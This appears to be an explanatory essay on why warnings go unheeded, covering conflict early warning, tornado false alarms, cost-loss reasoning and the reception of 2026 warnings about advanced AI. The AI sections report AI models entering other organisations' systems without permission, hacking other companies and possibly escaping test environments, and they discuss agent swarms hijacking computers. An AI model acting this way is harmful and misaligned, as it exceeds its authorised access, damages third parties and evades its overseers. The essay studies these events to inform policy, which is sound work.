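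Officials can believe a warning and still give dozens of others priority. In 2011 the EU's six-monthly watch-list of unstable countries had more than 40 entries. Member states could veto a country's inclusion, and some countries ranked high for reasons unrelated to their stability. Officials ended up using informal lists instead, with no agreed criteria for which countries mattered most. Brante and colleagues compare a current crisis to a crocodile near the canoe and a distant one to a waterfall down the river, and most people deal with the nearer danger first.

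Even a warning that gets priority may not lead to action, because the best time to act is usually before politicians are willing to. A mediator can do the most good early in a dispute, when few governments see any need for one. Once the danger is obvious, smaller measures such as mediation may no longer work. Fear of the risks can also prevent action. In 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, learned of a large store of weapons meant for militias from the Hutu majority. He asked for permission to seize it, but the UN refused.

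Small chances of failure at each stage add up to a large one. If a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five stages, its chance of leading to action is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Making one stage perfect raises this only to 41%. An organisation that fixes only the fault an inquiry found may therefore see little improvement.

### Warning as persuasion

*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning about war as an attempt to persuade a particular listener. Such a warning can contain a knowledge claim about what is likely to happen, a relevance claim about why it matters to the listener, and an action claim about what the listener should do. Many warnings contain only some of these.

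Suppose the incident monitor's staff in the invented hospital case wrote to the laboratory, "Two recent break-ins look alike, and a larger one may follow." This message contains only a vague knowledge claim. The staff could instead write that they saw a 15% chance of criminals using the model to shut down a hospital within six months, that the laboratory would probably face lawsuits, and that checking the identity of customers who ask for hacking help would take two weeks to set up. The laboratory might still disagree, but it would have to say whether it doubted the 15% estimate, the lawsuits or the two-week estimate.

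Who gives the warning also matters. Meyer and colleagues distinguish "inside-up" warnings, which diplomats and intelligence analysts send to their superiors, from "outside-in" warnings by journalists and charities. Outsiders usually have less to lose by raising an alarm early. De Franco adds that officials sometimes leak a report after failing to get attention internally (in Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*, 2022).

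Meyer reports that the most effective warners tended to know the decision-makers personally, have a good record, understand what the decision-makers cared about, share their broad political outlook and be willing to take professional risks. Some of these traits have little to do with whether the warning is correct, so an equally competent stranger with different politics starts at a disadvantage. An inquiry should not blame the stranger for that. Brante and colleagues note that listeners can also trust a source who is not neutral, if they know the source's political views well enough to allow for the bias.

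Persuasive warners also use terms that matter to the listener. One of the most successful warnings studied described the humanitarian suffering, but it also explained how the crisis would affect evangelical Christian voters and the leader's electoral chances. De Franco notes, however, that officials in a legalistic organisation may avoid the word "genocide" even when it is the most appropriate one. She also thinks organisations put too much value on warning early, because a recipient already dealing with several crises may be unable to use a very early warning.

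The researchers studied warnings inside the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They chose these six because all had made clear commitments to preventing conflict, according to *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019), a chapter of their book. De Franco found that none of the organisations she studied had adequate arrangements for warners and decision-makers to meet regularly and talk openly. Governments that have not committed to preventing conflict may well do worse.

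The book's last chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), lists six main influences on whether a warning persuades. Two concern the warners: how able and credible the insiders are, and whether a few highly credible outsiders take up the cause. Three concern the listeners: how much they have at stake in the country, what else competes for their attention, and which policies they already favour. The sixth is how hard the crisis is to diagnose. Explaining an ignored warning only by a lack of political will therefore leaves out at least half of the possible causes.

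### Rwanda, Darfur and Georgia

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed more than 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. Many scholars regard the genocide as the clearest case of leaders ignoring good warnings. Dorn and Matloff (2000) argue in *Preventing the Bloodbath* that the UN had a force in the country and the beginnings of an intelligence capability, but lacked the political will to use them. Roméo Dallaire, the force's commander, had received secret intelligence of a plot and found it convincing enough to start planning an intervention.

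Meyer and his co-authors checked the sources that such accounts cite. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), they report that most of these sources contained no warning and were more ambiguous than later writers claimed. An embassy might report murders or hate speech without saying that a massacre could follow. Readers who know about the genocide can easily add that conclusion themselves, so hindsight bias inflates the number of warnings they count.

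This finding weakens the claim that officials had plenty of warnings, but it does not excuse their response to Dallaire, who had specific evidence and proposed a specific action. Ambiguous warnings also cannot explain what officials did after the killing began in April. According to the encyclopedia article, policymakers avoided calling it genocide and withdrew some 2,000 peacekeepers. A fair verdict on Rwanda would therefore be more lenient about the months when most reports were unclear, and harsher about how officials responded to Dallaire's request and to the weeks of open slaughter.

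The warnings about Darfur succeeded, but late. War broke out in this region of western Sudan in 2003, and Brante and colleagues list that year among the EU's failures to prevent a conflict. The main warnings in *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) came in 2004 from Andrew Natsios, the head of the US government's aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's top humanitarian official in Sudan. Both were senior and credible, yet how much organisations listened to them varied between organisations and over time. Kapila eventually risked his career by describing the crisis on BBC radio. The paper counts Darfur as a successful "crisis warning", meaning that it helped draw attention to a disaster already under way.

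In August 2008 Georgia and Russia fought a five-day war over South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. European governments knew the area was dangerous. *War in Georgia*, written during the war and published by the European think tank ECFR, notes that Lithuania had been agitating about the problem and that the EU's foreign policy chief had visited Georgia in June. A few months earlier, warnings about Abkhazia, Georgia's other breakaway region, had partly succeeded.

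*Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness* (2019) finds that the effect of these warnings varied widely among EU governments. The governments differed in how threatening they found Russia, which policies they preferred and how far they trusted each source, and some suspected warners of national bias. The EU normally needs all its members to agree on foreign policy, so a warning that persuades Lithuania but not more sceptical governments may achieve little. The warners could have tried to find out what evidence the sceptics would accept.

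These case studies rely on a few crises and on the researchers' judgement of which documents count as warnings, so they cannot show how much each influence matters. They are still good evidence that claims that leaders were warned need checking. Meyer also recommends "a healthy dose of scepticism" towards leaders who explain why they missed or disbelieved a warning.

### A checklist for spotting Cassandras

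Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both worked for the US National Security Council, considered the problem from the listener's point of view. Their book *Warnings* (2017) describes how officials ignored experts who foresaw disasters such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. From these cases they drew up a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors, which they intend as a guide to judgement, not a formula. Garber's (2017) review of the book, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists some of the factors, and Clarke described others in his talk.

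| What to examine | Signs that a Cassandra may be going unheard |
|---|---|
| The warner | A recognised expert who relies on data, has usually never predicted a disaster before, feels personally responsible and may be annoyingly insistent |
| The decision-maker | Nobody is clearly in charge, or the person in charge has other plans or cannot follow the evidence |
| The danger | It has never happened before, sounds absurd, is complex or would require enormous changes |
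| The critics | They dismiss the warning without showing that the data are wrong, or somebody pays them to reject it |

The list mixes signs that bear on whether a warning is right, such as the warner's use of data, with signs that help explain why people might ignore it, such as having nobody in charge. A false warning can meet the same obstacles. For example, a danger that has never happened and sounds absurd may not be real.

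An accurate warning may also be ignored because it is the warner's first. Clarke's typical Cassandra has never predicted a disaster before. This usefully excludes people who predict one every year, but it also leaves listeners with no earlier warnings to check. Meyer found that warners were more persuasive when they had a good record of previous analysis and warnings, so people may lack one of the best reasons to listen to someone who fits Clarke's description.

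The larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy drew their factors from warners who proved right. Bayesian Investor notes that thousands of people as competent as the expert who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 warn that something is wrong with one company or another. He ignores most of them because he sees too little difference between their correct and mistaken warnings. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted vast famines in the 1970s. He was an expert, used data and campaigned insistently, but the famines did not come on the scale he predicted.

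Suppose 18 of 20 warners who proved right fit the checklist. If 18 of 20 comparable warners who proved wrong also fit, the checklist is useless. If only 6 of those 20 fit, fitting the checklist triples the odds that a warner is right. When one warning in 50 is right, this raises the probability from 2% to about 6%. The checklist helps, but about 94% of the warners who fit it would still be wrong.

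Researchers could run this test on old complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would take every complaint that alleged a large fraud in the same ten years, remove the names, and ask people who did not know the results to score each one with the checklist. The researchers could then see whether complaints about real frauds scored higher.

Bayesian Investor applied the checklist only to the Madoff case. He scored the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and critics low, and concluded that he would have given the case fairly low priority. He already knew about the fraud, so hindsight should have raised his scores, if anything. He expects Clarke and Eddy would disagree with some of them. One reader's attempt proves little, but it shows that people can apply the list differently even to one of the book's own cases.

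Fukushima offers a better comparison, because Japanese officials did not ignore everyone who warned them. Many people said the country's defences took too little account of a huge tsunami in 869, and at least one of them persuaded the people in charge to protect a nuclear site properly. The only difference Bayesian Investor could find in the book was that the person who succeeded seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. If that is right, it helps explain whom officials listen to, but it doesn't help us judge which warnings deserve attention.

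### When disbelief is reasonable

Someone who receives many warnings, most of them wrong, may be right to wait when responding is expensive. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said in 2002 that intelligence about possible threats crossed his desk "all the time" and that only some of it was reliable. According to Durodié's *Do Warnings Work?*, Blair thought acting on every general warning would do the terrorists' job for them.

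In a hypothetical case, an official receives 200 warnings a year, of which 4 are right. A full response to a warning costs $3 million and prevents a $60 million loss if the warning is right. Under the cost-loss rule, a response is worthwhile only if the warning has at least a 5% chance of being right, and these warnings have a 2% chance on average. The official can also pay $100,000 per warning for a quick check, which confirms 3 of the 4 correct warnings and wrongly confirms 10% of the 196 mistaken ones.

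| What the official does | Cost of checks and responses | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every warning | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Responds to every warning | $600 million | $240 million | −$360 million |
| Checks every warning and responds to those confirmed | About $88 million | $180 million | About +$92 million |

Ignoring every warning is far better than responding to all of them, so an official with only those two choices would be right to do nothing, even though four disasters would follow. Whoever gave each of the four correct warnings could then truthfully say that the official had ignored it. But an official who could have ordered the checks and didn't would have a much weaker defence. The checks would still miss one correct warning a year, but that miss would be excusable.

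If each loss were $600 million and the official could not check the warnings, the official should respond to all 200. When checking is possible, waiting a month for it adds little risk if the harm is at least a year away and the response takes a week. If the response takes eleven months, waiting much longer than a month is effectively a refusal, and the official should treat it as one when deciding.

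### Whether false alarms breed disregard

Many people assume that false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, a writer named Smith argued that sirens had sounded so often that residents were "unwittingly being trained to NOT act" (quoted in Schneier, 2012, *The Problem of False Alarms*). The argument is plausible, but testing it would require comparing Joplin with places where sirens sounded less often.

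American tornado warnings allow many such comparisons, because the National Weather Service records how often each area's warnings come true. The false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false alarms, was 74% over a five-year period ending in the mid-2010s. Only about one warning in four was followed by a tornado in the warned area.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compares deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that their study linked a high ratio in a region to a 29% to 40% higher likelihood of deaths and injuries. This is a large effect, but casualty records do not show whether people heard the warning or ignored it.

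Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households about what people had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet a county's ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were. The simple correlation between the two was only 0.075, where 1 is a perfect match.

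So people seemed to respond to something they had hardly noticed. Perhaps they picked up a relaxed attitude from neighbours or local broadcasters without counting the alarms themselves. Counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The 804 interviews came from only 17 counties, so the study compared only 17 local false alarm ratios, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the households in the sample completed an interview.

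Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

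The studies do agree that people have little idea of their county's real false alarm ratio. People may also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor's team asked them to define it, 41% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, 35% described an alarm with no good reason behind it, and nearly 9% did not know. If people forgive the first kind and resent the second, a single ratio that counts both will predict their behaviour poorly. The weather service could test this by explaining afterwards why each unfulfilled warning had been reasonable, but at the time of the study it had no way to tell people even that a warning had been a false alarm.

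Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect of false alarms either. Overall, false alarms may have a moderate effect on the public, but this is far from certain and cannot justify keeping quiet about a serious danger. Officials may react more strongly to false alarms than the public does, because they remember who warned them last time. Critics had accused the British government of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009, and Meyer thinks this memory may have led officials to underestimate the coronavirus in 2020. This is an interpretation of one case, but it resembles how a false alarm in May 1973 weakened Israel's chief of staff that October.

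False alarms take up people's time even when everyone obeys them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. Those warnings covered whole counties. Warning only the area around the storm saves time without requiring forecasters to ignore weaker signs of danger.

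Forecasters can also reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, US forecasters adopted "a higher threshold for warning" although their skill had not changed. As signal detection theory predicts, they issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes, and residents had less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit because false alarms are linked to deaths, but the case for it is much weaker if Lim and colleagues are right.

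### What helps, and what it costs

Attaching a recommended action to the warning has perhaps the most support of the measures people have proposed. Meyer thinks a model by Imperial College London influenced British coronavirus policy partly because it showed how deaths might change under each policy the government was considering. An opinion article for the World Economic Forum (2021) also advises people giving warnings to propose small, concrete steps. The evidence comes from case studies, and the successful warnings may have differed from the unsuccessful ones in other ways.

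People who warn of a danger can lose credibility about it if they recommend a response that is politically impossible. British officials at first found lockdowns like those in China and Italy inconceivable, so they did not study them in depth early on. Advisers who proposed only what seemed acceptable at that point would have left out the policy that Britain soon adopted. Forecasters can reduce the risk to their credibility by offering several options and estimating the effect of each, but this takes time and requires knowledge of policy that many forecasters lack.

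People can also agree on a response before any warning arrives. Trainor and colleagues found that household planning was one influence on how people responded to tornado warnings, and earlier studies they cite found that families with an emergency plan were more likely to take protective action. Cautious people are more likely to make plans, so the plans may explain only part of the difference. For governments, *The power and limits of data for peace* (2024), from the EU's security research institute (EUISS), suggests "anticipatory action protocols", though nobody has yet shown that these would prevent wars. The paper says the weak spot of the EU's conflict warning system is the lack of any mechanism to ensure sustained preventive action.

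For example, a group of hospitals could agree that if two of them report the same kind of break-in within a week, all of them will disconnect the affected software. Nobody would then have to persuade the others during the emergency. But the hospitals would also disconnect the software after false alarms, and a criminal who learned the rule could fake two small break-ins to make every hospital disconnect it. Brante and colleagues describe a similar danger in conflict prevention, where armed groups may provoke violence if they think it will reliably bring foreign intervention.

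An organisation can also name one person who must answer every serious warning by a fixed date. That person must accept the warning, ask for more evidence or refuse it with written reasons. This addresses Clarke's concern that it is often unclear who can respond, and Meyer also wants it to be clear who is responsible for acting or not acting. A written refusal would also help a later inquiry, because it records the official's reasons before anyone knows the outcome. The evidence for this measure comes from failures where nobody was clearly responsible, and the measure itself has not been tested directly. Clarke and Eddy proposed a National Warning Office in the White House with a similar purpose. Bayesian Investor thinks the office would be cheap enough to try but sees little in their book to suggest that it would make much difference.

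The main drawback of answering every warning is the time it takes. If a proper answer takes one working day, 200 warnings would take up most of an official's year. An official whose name is on every refusal also has a reason to approve too many precautions. An organisation could limit both problems by guaranteeing an answer only to warners who state the harm, its probability, when it could happen and what they want done. Somebody else would then have to collect the vaguer signs, because early evidence of a new danger seldom shows how likely the harm is or when it could happen.

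## How warnings about AI have been received

In 2026 many of the people who build advanced AI warned the public about it. Most of them named a harm and asked for something specific, but few said how likely the harm was.

### The warnings of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The breach alarmed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said it was the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

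A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

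In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

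Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown that same month. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July break-in also made him worry that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might, in 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked for limits to be agreed first among democratic countries, then worldwide.

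On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and some control over the general pace of AI development. He still opposed a pause.

### How far they got

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to the September call almost immediately. He told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, and argued that product liability should keep AI safe (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears were "becoming a panic". Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

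The main official response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

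The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. Sacks says the companies don't need the government to slow down, but if they slow down together without its approval, they may be breaking competition law. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance.

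As of 4 December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

| Warning | Furthest it had got by early December | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | OpenAI endorsed its aim, and the White House set up a hotline with China for AI incidents | Action: a hotline does not let anyone slow AI development |
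| Coxon's resignation, September | Public attention to AI risk surged | Unclear, because attention is hard to trace to a decision |
| Amodei's call, September | Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and companies signed the accord | Belief: Sacks doubted both the danger and the need for a law |
| Amodei's proposals, November | Congress had bills on similar lines | Priority: it had passed none of them |

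Fewer than three months had passed since Amodei's first essay, with an election in between, and the new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so it would be unfair to say that Congress ignored the warnings. A more serious problem is that the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, would take 18 months to bring most of its measures into force. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, those measures would have come too late even if Congress had voted immediately.

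### When the warner sells the product

AI companies sell the technology they warn about, may gain from the rules they ask for, and hold much of the evidence. Outsiders therefore have to judge a company's motives as well as its claims, far more than they would with a weather service's flood forecast.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of AI companies' warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown helps the company in the lead, and complicated rules cost a large company proportionally less than a new rival. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. In October, The Next Web reported on a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill,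 and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The companies' defenders can point to the sacrifices that came with the warnings. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape strict rules.

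An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of a warning matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious. A company would publish an alarming essay 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the essay is also good publicity. Reading the essay should raise the observer's estimate only to 27%. Suppose instead that the company would delay a model 50% of the time if the danger were serious, but only 10% of the time if it weren't. Learning of a delay should raise the estimate from 20% to 56%.

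Anthropic's real delay is weaker evidence than that. The delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which the company has commercial reasons to do anyway, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of the original schedule. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested a law might require of everyone. But the estimate stays at or above 20% in both examples. A warner's self-interest is a reason to give the warning little weight, but people are wrong to treat it as proof that the danger is false.

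It helps to look at warnings from people with different interests. Coxon gave up a job and criticised a former employer. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that many years of slowdown are needed and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a deal with China. None of them needs Anthropic to be ahead, but they share many ideas and sources with the companies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

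People can also accept the warning but reject the solution the warner proposes. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation too, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, if true, would be a good reason to oppose Amodei's bill but not to oppose every bill.

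### Two laboratories with private warnings

Sacks suggests that the companies should just slow down if they are really afraid. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers an explanation for why they don't. It models two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

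In the model, the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set their thresholds for action too high, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of some systems to stay in their old state when conditions change.

This example, which is not from the paper, shows how competition can raise the probability at which a laboratory should act. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. By the cost-loss rule, a laboratory without rivals should act if the probability of the loss is above 10%. If the project also costs the laboratory a lead worth $30 million, the threshold rises to 40%. If the rival carries on regardless, so that the project removes only half the danger, the threshold rises to 80%. Two such laboratories could both estimate a 60% chance of the loss and do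 nothing, although each would act if the other did.

Sharing evidence might get them out of the trap, but a laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate. The paper's other main result is that disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in the evidence.

Suppose a test looks alarming 60% of the time if the danger is serious and 20% of the time if it is slight. A laboratory names two tests in advance and runs them, and both look alarming. This outcome is nine times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is slight (0.6² ÷ 0.2²), so a rival who gave serious danger a 50% chance should raise that to 90%. If the laboratory instead runs ten tests and shows only the two worst results, a rival who knows this should move only to about 62%, because even with a slight danger there is a 62% chance that at least two of the ten would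 look alarming.

The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. The warning from the July break-in was unusually credible because other companies could search the records of their own tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported a testing incident. A claim that a secret model is speeding up research is harder to check. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of the AI race, assumes a delay before anyone else can observe a laboratory's internal capabilities, during which rivals can rely only on what the laboratory tells them. Evaluators with access to several companies could help, if the companies do not choose what the evaluators see.

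Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that one laboratory's restraint does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. In an illustrative case, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months. The figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that Anthropic's six-week delay is more useful as evidence of sincerity than for gaining time. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. However, publication would also give criminals access to the findings.

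### Would a warning shot help?

Many people expect that governments will act only after a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows the danger without destroying everything.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that humanity responds badly to shocks, and that if people do use a small disaster to stop the AI race, it will probably be because they were already worried. It therefore recommends preparing a response now.

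Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues, more radically, that a shock will change little unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy a very powerful AI. The prize is worth V, deploying the AI costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a disaster and each loses D. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize.

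Payoff for going first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Payoff for coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player rushes to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out and leaves V > I ÷ [π(1 − 2S)]. The size of the disaster does not affect the choice because a player who waits will suffer it anyway if the other one goes.

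In the next table, deploying lowers a player's payoff by 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. After a warning shot, both players believe that a disaster would lower each player's payoff by 300 instead of 100.

| How the players decide | Prize needed before the shock | Prize needed after it |
|---|---|---|
| They race each other | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Each deploys only if its own expected gain is positive | 37.5 | 87.5 |
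| They deploy only if it benefits both of them together | 62.5 | 162.5 |

The shock makes waiting much more desirable, but the racers behave exactly as before. Tan adds that the shock may even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer than the other's.

Changing the payoffs does work in the model. If the first player had to deposit 200 before deploying, and would lose it without an independent safety certificate, the racers' threshold before the shock would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the level that is best for the two combined. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

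The argument depends on what people learn from the shock. Tan assumes that they learn how bad a disaster would be. But they might also learn that the AI is less safe than they thought, and π does not cancel out. If π fell from 80% to 50%, the racers' threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. They would show some restraint, but still far too little for their joint good. Tan also discusses a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. They studied the choice before a race starts, whereas Tan thinks the race is already under way. A real race also has more than two players, and the loser may keep something.

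The events of 2026 partly support each side. In May the Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's Mythos model a "wakeup call" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026), as the White House considered testing powerful models before release. But Trump rejected one version of the resulting order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and others, according to Fortune (2026). In June he signed an order that kept the testing voluntary. The July break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training, and probably helped prompt the letter and the calls for a slowdown. These responses are evidence that shocks have some effect. However, by December no new federal law had made racing less attractive. The break-in also injured nobody, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster with many deaths.

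### Connecting warnings to someone who can act

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues designed a clearing house for newly discovered AI abilities that could do serious harm. They based it loosely on how security researchers privately report software flaws, as a team later did with the flaws in PHP.

In their plan, "finders", such as developers and independent researchers, report an AI model's ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator picks out the important reports and passes them to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. For instance, if a developer found before release that a model was good at attacking power stations, the defenders could use the same model to find and repair the weaknesses first. A lead agency for each type of danger would make it clear who has to respond.

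O'Brien and colleagues saw that vague definitions would distort what companies report to a coordinator. A company afraid of being punished for silence may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one afraid of losing legal protection may report too little. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for those who disclose a danger before a remedy exists. They also supported sharing general findings widely but giving the details only to trusted technical bodies, because a full description of a danger can help an attacker.

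The United States now has part of this system. In May 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements that give it access to several developers' models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that under a framework from August, companies can submit a model for testing up to 30 days before they release it.

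That channel is useful but narrower than the clearing house. Companies can decline to use it, and it covers models that are nearly ready for the public. The July break-in involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally, among others, so a check in the last month before release could easily have come too late. The threshold for testing is also classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the government is looking for the right things.

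Other proposals try to define in advance what counts as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* would adapt the lists of indicators that intelligence agencies use. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from banking regulation and proposes an alarm that would go off if, for example, several laboratories crossed the same danger threshold within a set period. Such an alarm would be harder to dismiss as one company's advertising, but it would come later than the first company's own warning and would still need somebody with the power to respond.

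### Warnings that nobody can score yet

Nobody knows yet how accurate the warnings about extreme AI risk are. Cassandra was ignored and was right, but officials may also ignore people who are wrong, so being ignored doesn't show that Coxon or Amodei is right. Having a stake in the outcome doesn't show that they are alarmists either.

Waiting will not settle the largest claims. An observer might think that Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade, taken as 10%, and a sceptic's estimate of 1% are equally likely to be right. Ten years of survival should then lower the observer's confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to about 48%.

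Smaller claims, such as Amodei's fear about hijacked computers, are easier to check. Its deadline falls between March and September 2027. He said only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, so the absence of one would not prove him wrong. Testers could instead see how far such a swarm spreads through a large isolated network. Amodei could make the test fairer by stating a probability now and agreeing with his critics on what result would count.

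At least one set of warnings may already have come true. Basu writes that, according to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. The executives have much to explain if employees specifically warned that agents might escape their test environments, but if employees only complained generally about haste, their warnings may seem clearer in hindsight than they were.
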